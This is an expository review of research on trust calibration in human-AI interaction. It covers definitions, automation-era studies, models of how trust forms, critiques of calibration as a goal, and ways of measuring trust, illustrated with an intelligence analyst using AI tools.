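# Trust Calibration in Human-AI Interaction: How the Algorithm, the Task and the User Interact Across an Analysis

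## What it means to trust an AI output the right amount

Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts an AI system and how far the system deserves that trust. Research on it began with studies of people who supervised industrial plants and aircraft, and now covers anyone who uses AI to gather, judge and write up information. A person who trusts the system too much lets its errors through, while one who trusts it too little goes without useful help.

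Suppose an analyst covers a country where army officers may be planning a coup. An AI system sifts through 4,000 reports that came in overnight and passes her 60. She hypothesizes that a garrison is moving without orders and has the system look for evidence for and against this. The system then drafts a one-page finding. Suppose also that the system catches 95 of every 100 relevant reports, judges the weight of evidence correctly about six times in ten, and writes roughly one unsupported sentence per page.

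The three jobs call for different levels of trust. She can rely heavily on the sifting, but she never sees the reports it missed, so she wouldn't notice a drop from 95 to 70. The verdict on her hypothesis deserves about as much weight as a colleague's hunch. The draft is almost all sound, and her trust matters least here because she can check each sentence against the reports and cut the bad one.

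### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by it. By this definition, the analyst hardly needs trust when she can check a sentence in ten seconds, because little uncertainty remains, or when an error in the sentence would have no consequences.

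Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust differently in 1995, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Lee and See called this the most widely accepted definition. Some authors go further and equate trust with the act of depending on someone. Lee and See defined trust as an attitude because workload and self-confidence also affect what a person does with a machine, and if we call the behaviour "trust", we can't separate those effects from the effect of trust itself.

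Some philosophers argue that people can rely on AI, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it, because trust requires good will or a sense of obligation in the one who receives it, and a machine has neither. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, accept that this may be right but answer that it doesn't change the psychology, since people do treat AI systems as things they can trust. In a preprint they cite, participants found "I trust the AI" a natural thing to say and "I trust the moon" an unnatural one. The objection also matters little to the study of calibration, because Lee and See's definition of trust requires only an attitude in the user.

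Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves trust for a given task. Stracuzzi and Speed (2020), in *Research Needs for Trusted Analytics in National Security Settings*, a briefing from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, treat trust as something measured in the user and trustworthiness as a property of the software. Users can't observe that property directly and have to infer it from cues, so engineers can build a trustworthy system that nobody trusts. Everett and colleagues stress that the inference can be wrong in both directions, since users may doubt a sound system or judge an unsound one excellent.

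Reliance is the behaviour of accepting an AI output or acting on it. It usually goes with trust, but either can occur without the other. An analyst with twenty minutes before a briefing may paste in a machine summary that she distrusts because she would otherwise have no summary. Conversely, Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on.

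For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), researchers interviewed students and had them think aloud about answers from AI and from human experts. The students trusted the experts more but relied on the AI more, largely because it was easy to reach and let them ask anonymously. These interviews cannot establish how common the pattern is, but they suggest that making AI more accurate might not reduce some overreliance, since accuracy was not why these students used it. Everett and colleagues describe a similar gap in a cross-cultural preprint. People said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet they revised their judgements to a similar degree after advice from either.

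### Calibration and discrimination

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness for the task at hand. Lee and See drew this as a graph, with the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, with overtrust above it and distrust below. They also described the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes levels of capability; when it is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. The analyst who trusts the system to different degrees for sifting, testing and drafting has high functional specificity. If she also trusts the sifting less in a week when many reports arrive in a dialect the system handles badly, she has high temporal specificity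 as well.

Trust that matches a system's trustworthiness only by luck may not count as calibrated. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the view that trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives a case that fails this test, in which a person may trust a system highly because it agrees with her, without having assessed its advice. Her trust might match the system's trustworthiness, and so sit on Lee and See's diagonal, but it would stay just as high if the system got worse and kept agreeing with her.

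A user whose trust in a system is well founded still has to decide which of its outputs to accept. That takes discrimination, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones case by case, and a user can be well calibrated without it. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. One analyst knows the 80 per cent figure but cannot tell good answers from bad, so she accepts 80 of them at random. On average she accepts 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and rejects 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones, which makes 32 mistakes. A second analyst accepts everything and makes 20 mistakes. A third accepts the 80 right answers, rejects the rest and makes none. The first and third analysts both accept answers at a rate that matches the system's accuracy, but the first makes more mistakes than the analyst who accepts everything.

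Her 16 wrong acceptances are overreliance, and her 16 wrong rejections are underreliance. Both terms describe how a choice turned out, not whether it was reasonable. When a wrong output shows no sign of the error, a careful analyst may well accept it too.

A rise in average trust is therefore not an achievement in itself. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, sets the goal that users recognise when reliability is high or low and adapt accordingly. Stracuzzi and Speed write, "Trust is not the goal." They want appropriate use and better decisions, and they point out that a person can trust a system appropriately and still use it badly.

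### Origins in the study of automation

The problem is older than modern AI. As plants and cockpits acquired automatic controllers, operators went from running the process to supervising the machine that ran it. Bainbridge (1983) noted the irony that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human contribution may be. The supervisor has to decide when to step in, and Sheridan had already argued in 1975 that trust might guide that decision as it does between people. Lee and See credit Muir (1987) and Lee and Moray (1994) with the idea that such trust can be well or badly calibrated.

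Much of the early evidence came from simulated pasteurisation plants. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments in which operators divided the work between manual control and three automatic controllers. A fault lowered their trust over several trials, not just the one in which it occurred. A statistical model that combined trust, operators' confidence in their own manual control and their individual biases explained 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in the use of the controllers. Because the model combined all three factors, this large share cannot be credited to trust alone.

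Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, found that operators used the automation when they trusted it, worked by hand when they distrusted it, and monitored it less the more they trusted it. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust spread to another function of the same component but not to an independent component, so the operators' trust showed some functional specificity, though it was coarse. However, when Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. This casts doubt on the sequence Muir and Moray reported, from faith through dependability to predictability.

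In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished two errors in using automation. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to failures of monitoring and biased decisions, and disuse is neglect. They blamed much disuse on false alarms, which often occur because the designer ignored how rarely the danger arises. (They used a third term, abuse, for designers and managers automating a function without regard for the people who must work with it.) Lee and See give examples of both misuse and disuse. Pilots trusted an autopilot and did not intervene as it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Both errors can occur among the same kinds of people and with the same kinds of machines.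 *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army, found that operators often make both.

Lee and See's 2004 review combined these ideas. It linked overtrust to misuse and distrust to disuse. It also made calibration, resolution and specificity the standard for appropriate trust, and added an account of how trust forms.

### Algorithm, task and user

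Parasuraman and Riley also warned that interactions between factors, and large differences between individuals, make it hard to predict whether a person will use automation. Later researchers have grouped the factors, but prediction remains difficult. According to *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), research has converged on a model in which trust depends on the AI system, the human user and the context. For work with information, these three groups are the algorithm, the user and the task. The algorithm group includes accuracy, the kinds of error the algorithm makes and how its output reaches the person. Stracuzzi and Speed list most of the factors in the other two groups. Those for the task are workload, time limits, difficulty and consequences. Those for the user are past experience with such systems, a general propensity to trust and the ability to do the job alone.

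Common sense does not reliably predict how these factors operate. Lee and See review a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman compared people who scored high and low on a scale of complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the more complacent group detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for the less complacent group.

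The effects of the algorithm, the task and the user can depend on one another. For example, an explanation that helps an expert spot an error may only reassure a novice, which would be an interaction between explanation and user. Building separate designs for experts and novices is justified only if there is a crossover interaction, meaning that the best design for one group is not the best for the other. If both groups do best with the explanation and differ only in how much they gain, one design serves them both.

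The task changes as an analysis proceeds. The US National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019), a research agenda for intelligence analysis, divides an analyst's work into five activities. Four are phases of a single analysis: framing the question, gathering and filtering information, analysing it, and reporting the result. The fifth, building expertise when time permits, happens between analyses. The survey describes how AI might help in each phase, by suggesting questions that other analysts had raised, recommending reports, searching for evidence for and against a hypothesis, and drafting the text once the analyst had chosen which hypothesis to present. An error in one phase carries into the next. If the system drops a report during filtering, that report cannot count against the hypothesis later, and the finished draft will not show that it is missing.

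### Why analysis is a hard case

An operator who leaves a pump on automatic soon sees whether it works, but an analyst who accepts an assessment of a foreign government's intentions may learn whether it was right only after five years, or never. A warning may also prompt action that prevents the event it predicted. Stracuzzi and Speed list this lack of known answers among the reasons laboratory findings may not apply to national security work.

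They illustrate the difficulty with the example of a doctor who has a coronavirus test result, a list of symptoms and a patient's history. Someone who knew how all of these relate to the disease could calculate the ideal diagnosis and compare the doctor's with it. If hers differed, she may have given the test too much or too little weight. But she may instead have seen patients in whom the symptoms meant something else, weighed the symptoms badly, or weighed everything well and then reasoned badly. Only misweighting the test is clearly a fault of trust, and nobody can tell from the diagnosis alone which of these happened. In most intelligence problems, nobody knows the ideal answer either.

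The events that analysts look for are also rare. The National Academies cite studies of mammography and baggage screening in which people missed uncommon targets more often than common ones, partly because they required stronger evidence before reporting one and partly because they stopped searching sooner. A computer does not tire as people do, but when the event is rare, even a good system will probably produce many more false alarms than true ones. The survey describes a hypothetical AI system that finds two important factors linking activities that no one had connected, but lists them with 100 spurious connections. An analyst who has learned that such lists are nearly all noise judges the system fairly, but may still discard the two factors that matter.

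The survey committee took the problem of trust from older work on automation and applied it to AI agents that it expected in the future. It challenged researchers to find out how people can make the best use of imperfect information from AI. Among other things, it asked whether a system should pass on only the information most likely to be useful, at the risk of omitting something critical that looks minor, or pass on a great deal and leave the analyst to sort it. It also asked whether the system should loosen its filter when an analyst keeps marking its finds as uninteresting.

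The committee also asked whether the AI's information should arrive before, during or after the person's first decision. It expected the timing to affect outcomes and saw no straightforward answer. An analyst who sees the machine's hypothesis first may anchor on it and filter out what does not fit, a bias the survey describes in people working with their own hypotheses. If she commits to a judgement first, she can compare it with the machine's, but the work is done twice. She has this choice when she tests a hypothesis but hardly has it when the system sifts reports, because nobody will read 4,000 of them to form their own view of which 60 matter.

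## Theories of how trust in AI forms and changes

Most theories of trust in AI are descriptive models. They identify the factors that shape trust and propose a process that links them, but don't predict what a particular person will do. An example makes them easier to compare. Suppose an analyst gets a new tool that extracts the names, places and dates of troop movements from reports. Eight of its first 20 entries are wrong. The developers then fix a fault without telling her, and 98% of entries are right from then on. She can check any entry against its source report. If her trust were well calibrated, it would start low and end high.

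### The bases of trust and the feedback loop

Lee and See hold that people use three kinds of information to decide how far to trust automation. Performance is what the automation does, including its past reliability. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether it is being used as they intended. These correspond to the ability, integrity and benevolence that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman had named as grounds for trusting people. Because a machine has no intentions of its own, purpose refers to its designers' intentions.

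A person can infer one kind of information about a tool from another. If the tool gets dates wrong whenever a report uses a local calendar, the analyst learns something about its process. If she knows the developers built it for newspaper articles, she can guess how it will perform on field reports. Trust based on several kinds of information tends to be more stable than trust based on only one.

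People take in this information by reasoning about it, judging by category and reputation, or reacting with feeling when a machine meets or breaks their expectations. Lee and See consider feeling the most influential. They also mention an experiment on reputation in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that exaggerated the alarms' reliability counteracted the effect.

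The resulting trust combines with workload, perceived risk and self-confidence to form an intention to rely on the machine. Trust also affects how later trust develops, because people learn about a machine mostly by using it. Someone who distrusts it and leaves it off gets little evidence that would change her mind. Two operators whose initial trust differs only slightly can therefore end up with very different levels of trust if only one of them switches the machine on.

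In the shared case, this loop would leave the analyst trusting the tool less than its reliability warrants. In a 1998 study by Fox and Boehm-Davis, reviewed by Lee and See, low initial reliability lowered trust and reliance even after reliability had improved. How far her trust falls would depend on how predictable the errors are as well as how many there are. Unpredictable small faults damaged trust more than a large but constant one, so if all eight errors involve the local calendar, she can correct for them and her trust may hardly drop. Her confidence in her own work also matters. When a navigation aid made errors, drivers in a familiar city lost more trust in it than drivers in an unfamiliar one.

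The loop should also be weaker for some machines than for others. An operator who takes manual control of a pump can no longer see how well the automatic controller would have run it. The analyst can still look at the tool's entries while she compiles her own, so she might notice the repair. She would be unable to do this with a system that filters thousands of reports and shows her only the ones it keeps.

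### Layers of trust, and a formula

Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust*, reviewed 127 studies and sorted their findings into three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation of any kind, which varies with age, gender, culture and personality. Situational trust varies with the difficulty, workload and risk of the task, and with the user's expertise, self-confidence, mood and attention. Learned trust comes from experience of the system's performance. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, summarise the model as saying that a system's appearance and manner of communicating affect trust only to the extent that the user thinks they affect its performance.

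On this account, the early errors lower the analyst's learned trust and the later successes raise it. Her disposition sets her initial trust, and the situation raises or lowers it. But the three layers alone don't determine whether a trusting disposition reduces the effect of the first errors, or how fast learned trust recovers, so the model allows for recovery in a day or no recovery at all.

Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), were more exact. They wrote the trust of a user *u* in a system *s* in a context *a* as

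T(u, s, a) = UTP(u) × PST(u, s, a)

UTP, or user trust potential, is what the user brings: personality, culture, age, gender, technical competence and experience with AI. PST, or perceived system trustworthiness, is this user's view of this system in this context. Both run from 0 to 1. PST is itself a product of two quantities, a score for the user's experience of the system (mainly its usability) and its perceived technical trustworthiness (PTT). PTT is a weighted sum over nine characteristics, among them accuracy, reliability, explainability and privacy:

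PTT = Σ p_c × (m_c / r_a)

Here p_c is the share of importance the user gives to characteristic *c*, m_c is its measured value, and r_a is the risk in the context, rated from 1 to 10. Stanton and Jensen offered the multiplication only as an illustration and left the real relationship to further research. NIST withdrew the draft in January 2023.

They worked through two systems that are both 90 per cent accurate. One recommends music to a student, at risk 2, and the other suggests diagnoses to a doctor in critical care, at risk 10. Dividing accuracy by risk gives 0.45 for the music and 0.09 for the diagnosis. The student gives accuracy 9 of the 44 points he distributes, so it contributes 0.092 to his PTT. The doctor gives it 9 of 65, so it contributes 0.012. (The draft has 0.011, because of a slip in the division.)

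Because the PTT formula divides by risk, a diagnostic system with every characteristic at 100 per cent gets a PTT of only 0.1 at risk 10. The student's music system gets 0.29, although Stanton and Jensen set its objectivity, accountability and privacy at zero. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman had more plausibly treated risk as a threshold, so that a person acts on trust when her trust exceeds the risk she perceives.

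The formula also has no term for time. Suppose the analyst's UTP is 0.8, the risk is 2, she cares only about accuracy and the tool is perfectly usable. Her trust is 0.24 when she perceives the tool's accuracy as 60 per cent and 0.39 when she perceives it as 98 per cent. The second figure is the same whether or not she has ever seen an error. Early errors could have a lasting effect only through her perception of the accuracy, and the formula doesn't describe how that perception changes.

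### From cues to judgements

Liao and Sundar's MATCH model (2022) concerns how users form their perceptions from cues, such as a confidence score, a published accuracy figure or a certificate. Some users think a cue through, while others apply a rule of thumb, such as assuming that a precise number must come from a careful calculation. Liao and Sundar want designers to choose cues that reflect real trustworthiness, preferably ones that are hard to fake. In the shared case, the analyst's trust would depend on which cues reach her. If the tool displays high confidence from the first day and she checks nothing, neither the errors nor the repair will affect her trust.

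In 2021, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues drew a related distinction between warranted and unwarranted trust. Benk and Sokol, in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, describe the usual way to tell them apart. Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so researchers change the trustworthiness and see whether people's reliance changes with it. The unannounced repair is such a test. If the analyst relies on the tool more afterwards and nothing else has changed, the improvement probably caused the increase. If she would have relied on it just as much without the repair, her trust is unwarranted. The test is imperfect because reliance also changes for other reasons, such as a deadline.

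*Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), a paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory in the journal *Frontiers in Computer Science*, sets out the path from cue to behaviour in more detail. The system gives off objective cues, which the user interprets to form perceptions of its performance, process and purpose. These perceptions produce an attitude towards the system, and the attitude leads to behaviour.

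Individual differences affect how people trust and use AI in three ways. At first, a person who knows nothing about a tool relies on her general beliefs about machines. Later, her traits affect how she processes what she sees. Someone given to "all-or-none thinking" believes that people should abandon a machine once it makes an error, while someone with a high "need for cognition", who enjoys effortful thought, may try to find out how the machine works. Some traits also affect behaviour directly. A complacent person may not check a tool's output, whatever she thinks of the tool.

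The model then places attitudes on two scales, one running from positive to negative feeling and the other from low to high mental effort. Trust and distrust both involve moderate effort, but trust is positive and distrust is negative. Suspicion combines high effort with negative feeling, curiosity combines high effort with positive feeling, and complacency involves low effort.

This explains how two analysts with the same tool and task could come to trust it differently. One thinks in all-or-none terms and drops the tool after the first day. The other grows curious about the errors, traces them to the local calendar, keeps watching and sees them stop. The model implies that trust recovers slowly for most people, because bad first interactions create a negative picture of the system that takes time and effort to change.

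### Trust over repeated episodes of work

McGrath and colleagues designed CHAI-T for people and AI systems that work together over a long period. They were responding to *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022), a chapter in a National Academies report on human-AI teams. The chapter called for models of how trust evolves rather than more lists of factors that affect it.

The structure of CHAI-T is based on research on human teams. Its inputs are characteristics of the user, the technology and the context. These shape trust and the team's processes, which influence each other and together produce outputs such as collaboration or good performance. The outputs then become inputs to the next round. Each round is a "performance episode", a stretch of work with a goal and with feedback available. McGrath and colleagues give the example of an AI that monitors data and alerts a person to a reading it can't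 identify. The episode ends when the person has dealt with the alert. Their list of ten team processes comes from earlier research and includes setting goals, coordinating, and watching a teammate's work for errors. They expect much of the trust calibration to happen during this last process.

For the analyst, each batch of reports could be an episode. After errors in the first batch, she begins the second with less trust and checks more entries. If her team routinely checks entries, she will notice the improvement within a few batches and can then check less. Without this routine, her distrust may last. The same feature can also matter more at one stage than at another. For example, an explanation of how the tool works may be essential while trust is forming but add little once it is established.

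CHAI-T doesn't specify how quickly this would happen. McGrath and colleagues cite evidence that early performance affects trust in human co-workers more than later performance does, but they warn against assuming that human team processes carry over to teams with AI. They also cite research in which trust in robots tended to start low and rise, while trust in AI without a body tended to start high and fall. If so, the analyst probably began with high expectations, which the eight errors disappointed.

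### Interactions, and whether the models could be wrong

Researchers have named more than 470 factors that affect trust in AI, according to a count cited by McGrath and colleagues. A list that long is little help to system designers, who need to know how the algorithm, the task and the user combine. Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, complained that earlier models only hinted at the role of a technology's domain, such as transport, and did not specify how it interacts with other factors.

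McGrath and colleagues compare two meta-analyses that suggest such interactions matter. A 2011 analysis found that the user and the environment had little influence on trust in robots, while a 2021 analysis found that both had a significant influence on trust in AI. McGrath and colleagues conclude that different factors matter for different technologies. They may be right, but the analyses were ten years apart and drew on different studies, so the technology may not account for the whole difference.

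Lee and See describe interactions. Their review includes experiments in which people with highly reliable automation missed its failures when they had other tasks, while people whose only task was to monitor it caught almost all of them. The 2025 *Frontiers* model centres on interactions between user and algorithm, since an explanation that is clear to an expert may be opaque to a novice. Hoff and Bashir's layers are closer to a classification. CHAI-T allows for interactions but leaves researchers to specify them for each application.

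Stanton and Jensen's formula has interactions built in. Raising PST by 0.2 adds 0.2 to the trust of a user whose UTP is 1, but only 0.1 if it is 0.5. That difference alone can't change which of two systems a user trusts more, but the weights a user gives to the systems' characteristics can. Suppose system A is 95 per cent accurate and scores 50 per cent for explainability, while system B scores 80 and 90. At risk 1 and with equal usability, a user who gives accuracy 80 per cent of the weight and explainability 20 rates A at 0.86 and B at 0.82. A user with the opposite weights rates A at 0.59 and B at 0.88. This is a crossover interaction in trust, and it doesn't follow that either user would make better decisions with the system she trusts more.

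It is hard to say what evidence would count against some of these models. Muir predicted in 1987 that trust in a machine would begin with its predictability and end with faith, but her later experiment with Moray found the reverse order. Lee and See reconciled the two by arguing that trust has no fixed order and follows whatever information is available. This is sensible, but a theory that fits either order doesn't predict which one will occur. The feedback loop is easier to test. If distrust lasted just as long for tools whose work stays visible as for tools that people have to switch on to observe, the loop could not be the main reason distrust lasts.

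Hoff and Bashir called their model a "new lens" for viewing variation in trust, and it is hard to refute because almost any new factor will fit into one of its layers. It does make one testable claim, that a system's appearance affects trust only by changing how people perceive its performance. That claim would be wrong if people trusted a more attractive version of a system more while rating its performance the same. In the NIST draft, only the illustrative multiplication is definite enough to test. A bad result in a study using CHAI-T would refute the particular model that a researcher had built with the framework, but not the framework itself.

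*Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* presents its propositions as testable hypotheses, and some of them are testable. For example, calibrated trust should go with moderate mental effort, so a study in which calibration kept improving as effort rose would count against the model. Two other propositions can predict opposite outcomes. General beliefs about machines should matter less as users gain information, but they should also affect how users process that information. A user with all-or-none beliefs about machines might still distrust a tool a month after it was repaired, which would fit the second proposition, or might have come to trust it, which would fit the first. The model needs to specify when each effect is stronger.

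### Trust beyond one user and one machine

The National Academies committee criticised the shortage of dynamic models, but its deeper objection was that many researchers study trust only as something that makes a person rely on a machine or comply with it. It argued that this neglects the organisation around the person, including how its goals change and what colleagues say about the system. People may lose trust in a system that performs well because it acts on information they can't see and appears to be pursuing a different goal. For example, if a system keeps ranking a dull customs report above news from a garrison, an analyst can't easily tell whether it has malfunctioned or found a connection she missed.

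The committee also wanted researchers to measure distrust separately from trust. Suspecting that an adversary has hacked a system is different from doubting its accuracy, and an intelligence analyst may have reason to do both.

This objection applies more to the experiments than to Lee and See's theory. Their definition already separates trust from reliance, and their model includes the organisation. For example, people trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role. In the shared case, a colleague's remark that the tool has improved could lead the analyst to use it again when her own experience would not. But Lee and See acknowledged that very little research had examined the organisational and cultural context of trust in automation, and their feedback loop runs between one operator and one machine.

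The committee also doubted that calibration is enough for good performance. It quoted Chiou and Lee's argument that calibration makes no difference when the person's and the machine's performance are highly correlated. Suppose each is right in 80 cases out of 100. If both are wrong in the same 20, the person can't get more than 80 right whichever answers she chooses, but if their errors never overlap, she could get all 100 right by always choosing the correct answer.

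### Is calibration the right goal?

Benk and Sokol argue that researchers apply trust calibration to problems it doesn't fit. It suits what decision theorists call small-world problems, where someone could list the options, the possible states of the world and their consequences. The probabilities may be unknown, but people could in principle find them out. In a large-world problem, nobody can make such a list.

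They give the example of a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures his head. He was right to trust the tool about distance, but shelter and footing mattered more. He could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone with more experience. A tool that offers a single answer to accept or reject draws attention away from these other ways of handling uncertainty.

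Benk and Sokol argue that calibration assumes that someone can tell whether the AI's output is correct, that the standard for judging it does not change, and that the question is settled. All three assumptions are doubtful when an analyst asks whether a country is heading for a coup. No one may ever know what the officers intended, the AI's hypotheses may change what she is looking for, and the real danger may be a mutiny over pay, which her question leaves out. Benk and Sokol would prefer AI systems that help people structure the problem and choose a strategy, and that let them contest and negotiate what is uncertain. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no experiment in which people who thought in terms of trust questioned an AI less.

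Defenders of calibration can answer that the hiker's trust was not calibrated in Lee and See's full sense. Purpose is one of the bases of trust, and a hiker who understood that the tool was built to find short paths would not have relied on it to find safe ones. This is a good answer, but understanding the tool's purpose would only help him see when to stop relying on it, not which question to ask instead.

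*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) makes the stronger claim that nobody can reach the best decision for a "given goal" without calibrated trust. It treats calibration as broader than accepting or rejecting an answer, because it includes cases in which the person should decide without hearing from the AI at all. But the claim is limited to a "given goal", which supports part of Benk and Sokol's point, since people facing a large-world problem are still working out the goal. Chiou and Lee's argument also counts against calling calibration necessary, because a person does equally well without it if they make the same errors as the machine.

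Calibration can also use a standard that changes. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for calibrating trust while a system is running, repeatedly estimates the user's trust, H, and the system's trustworthiness, M, and calculates the gap, Δ = H − M. If the gap exceeds a threshold in either direction, the testbed warns the user and sends a prompt to the language model. Designers can set a lower threshold where the risk is higher. This approach can handle a system whose quality changes, as the analyst's tool did. It helps less when nobody can say what a correct output would be, because there is then little basis for estimating trustworthiness.

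Benk and Sokol anticipate the reply that calibration only needs a better formal definition. Guo and colleagues proposed one in 2024 that relies on known utilities and an optimal benchmark, but Benk and Sokol argue that it works only when the decision problem is already settled. They accept calibration for such problems, which are common because a large question usually contains many small ones. Nobody can score an analyst's judgement about a coup this week, but she can check whether a report gives the date that the tool extracted, or whether a source said what the draft attributes to it. Calibrated trust is a reasonable aim for such work, but it is much less useful when she is deciding what to ask. The better test of an AI system then may be whether it helps her notice that she has asked the wrong question.

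## How studies measure whether trust is well placed

A study of calibration has to measure both a person's trust and the system's trustworthiness. Trust has been difficult to measure from the start. In 1994 Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, report that the information helped people calibrate their confidence in the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Whether the information seemed to succeed would therefore have depended on whether a researcher measured confidence or decisions.

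### The judge-advisor design

Many experiments now use the judge-advisor design, which comes from research on how people use advice from one another. A person (the judge) answers a question alone, sees the advice, and answers again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) adopted this design in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* because researchers can't tell from the final answer alone whether the advice had any effect. If an analyst and an AI both say that a photograph shows tanks, the analyst may have followed the AI or spotted the tanks herself.

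Suppose she judges 200 photographs in this way, and each either shows tanks or doesn't. On her own, she is right about 150, and the AI is right about 180. Suppose also, for simplicity, that she never changes her answer when the AI agrees with her.

| Her first answer | The AI's advice | Photographs | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 140 | 140 | 0 |
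| Wrong | Right | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With the AI's help she gets 172 right, more than the 150 she gets alone but fewer than the AI's 180. Schemmer and colleagues look only at the 50 photographs on which she and the AI initially disagreed. On the other 150 photographs, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself.

Asking participants to answer before they see the advice may change how they treat it, so a judge-advisor experiment may alter the reliance it is meant to measure. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* cites evidence that overreliance falls when people must make their own judgement before they see the AI's. But Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy or error rates when they asked people to predict whether a defendant would be re-arrested. They compared people who answered before seeing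 the AI's prediction with people who saw it alongside the question. Guo, Wu and colleagues re-analysed this experiment in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) and questioned the comparison, because the best attainable scores differed between the two groups. Many tools show their answer at once, so judge-advisor experiments may understate how much people rely on them.

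### Asking people how far they trust

Trust is an attitude, so the obvious way to measure it is to ask people about it. Ueno and colleagues estimated that 89 per cent of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. The most common is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Seven of its 12 statements express trust and five express distrust. Jian and colleagues wrote the scale for automation in general, so researchers often replace "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", but they rarely check that the altered version still measures the same thing.

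Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested Jian and colleagues' questionnaire with 1,485 participants, who filled it in after watching interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. Jian and colleagues had treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, but the new data did not fit that model. The fit was acceptable only when the researchers treated trust and distrust as two separate factors, meaning underlying attitudes that can vary independently.

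Many studies reverse the answers to the distrust statements and average all 12 into one score. On a scale of 1 to 7, an analyst who finds a tool competent but fears that an adversary has tampered with it might mark 6 for every trust and distrust statement. Her score would be 4.3. A colleague with no opinion who marks 4 throughout would score 4.0, so their scores are close even though their attitudes are very different. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend measuring trust and distrust separately, as the National Academies committee had also urged. By one estimate they cite, only 6 per cent of papers on human-AI interaction measure distrust.

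Two earlier studies of the same questionnaire support the finding. Still, all the trust statements are worded positively and all the distrust statements negatively, so some of the split between trust and distrust could come from how people respond to negative wording.

Even with a sound questionnaire, a researcher can't tell whether trust is too high, because a score of 5.2 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular level of accuracy. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, published in May 2026, reports an attempt to solve this by measuring trust and accuracy on the same scale. In the experiment, 418 adults in the United Kingdom each looked at 15 AI predictions about whether a skin lesion was cancerous. For each prediction, they used three sliders that ran from 0 to 100 to rate how much they trusted it, how trustworthy they found it and how accurate they thought it was.

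The three ratings were almost interchangeable. Trust correlated with perceived trustworthiness at .93 and with estimated accuracy at .87, and the latter two correlated with each other at .91. The researchers concluded that people may not reliably tell these concepts apart without guidance. Some overlap is expected, since people ought to trust what they find trustworthy, and a bonus for the best accuracy estimates may have kept participants thinking about accuracy throughout. But because the correlations are so high, an effect that appears on all three sliders should not be counted as three separate findings.

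The participants also completed a 30-item trust questionnaire after the task. The researchers had divided the predictions into five sets of differing quality, and each participant saw one set. The set a participant saw explained 6.4 per cent of the variation in trust and trustworthiness ratings of single predictions, but only 0.2 per cent of the variation in questionnaire scores. Disclosing the model's limits also had a reliable effect only on the ratings of single predictions. A general questionnaire may therefore miss changes that people notice from case to case.

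To measure calibration, the researchers calculated how far each person's trust ratings were from the system's performance. They used six benchmarks, and the choice of benchmark can determine whether trust appears well placed. For example, an analyst's tool might search 4,000 reports and pass her 60, of which 42 are relevant. Its precision (the share of the reports it passes on that are relevant) is then 70 per cent. If its recall (the share of all relevant reports that it catches) is 95 per cent, a trust rating of 70 would match its precision but fall 25 points below its recall.

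Scores of this kind can also mislead. The set of predictions explained 6.4 per cent of the variation in the original ratings, and about 31 per cent once the researchers had turned the ratings into distances from the benchmarks. They took this rise as a sign that participants noticed differences in quality. However, some of it may come from the benchmarks themselves, which differed between sets, so the distances could differ even if every participant gave the same rating.

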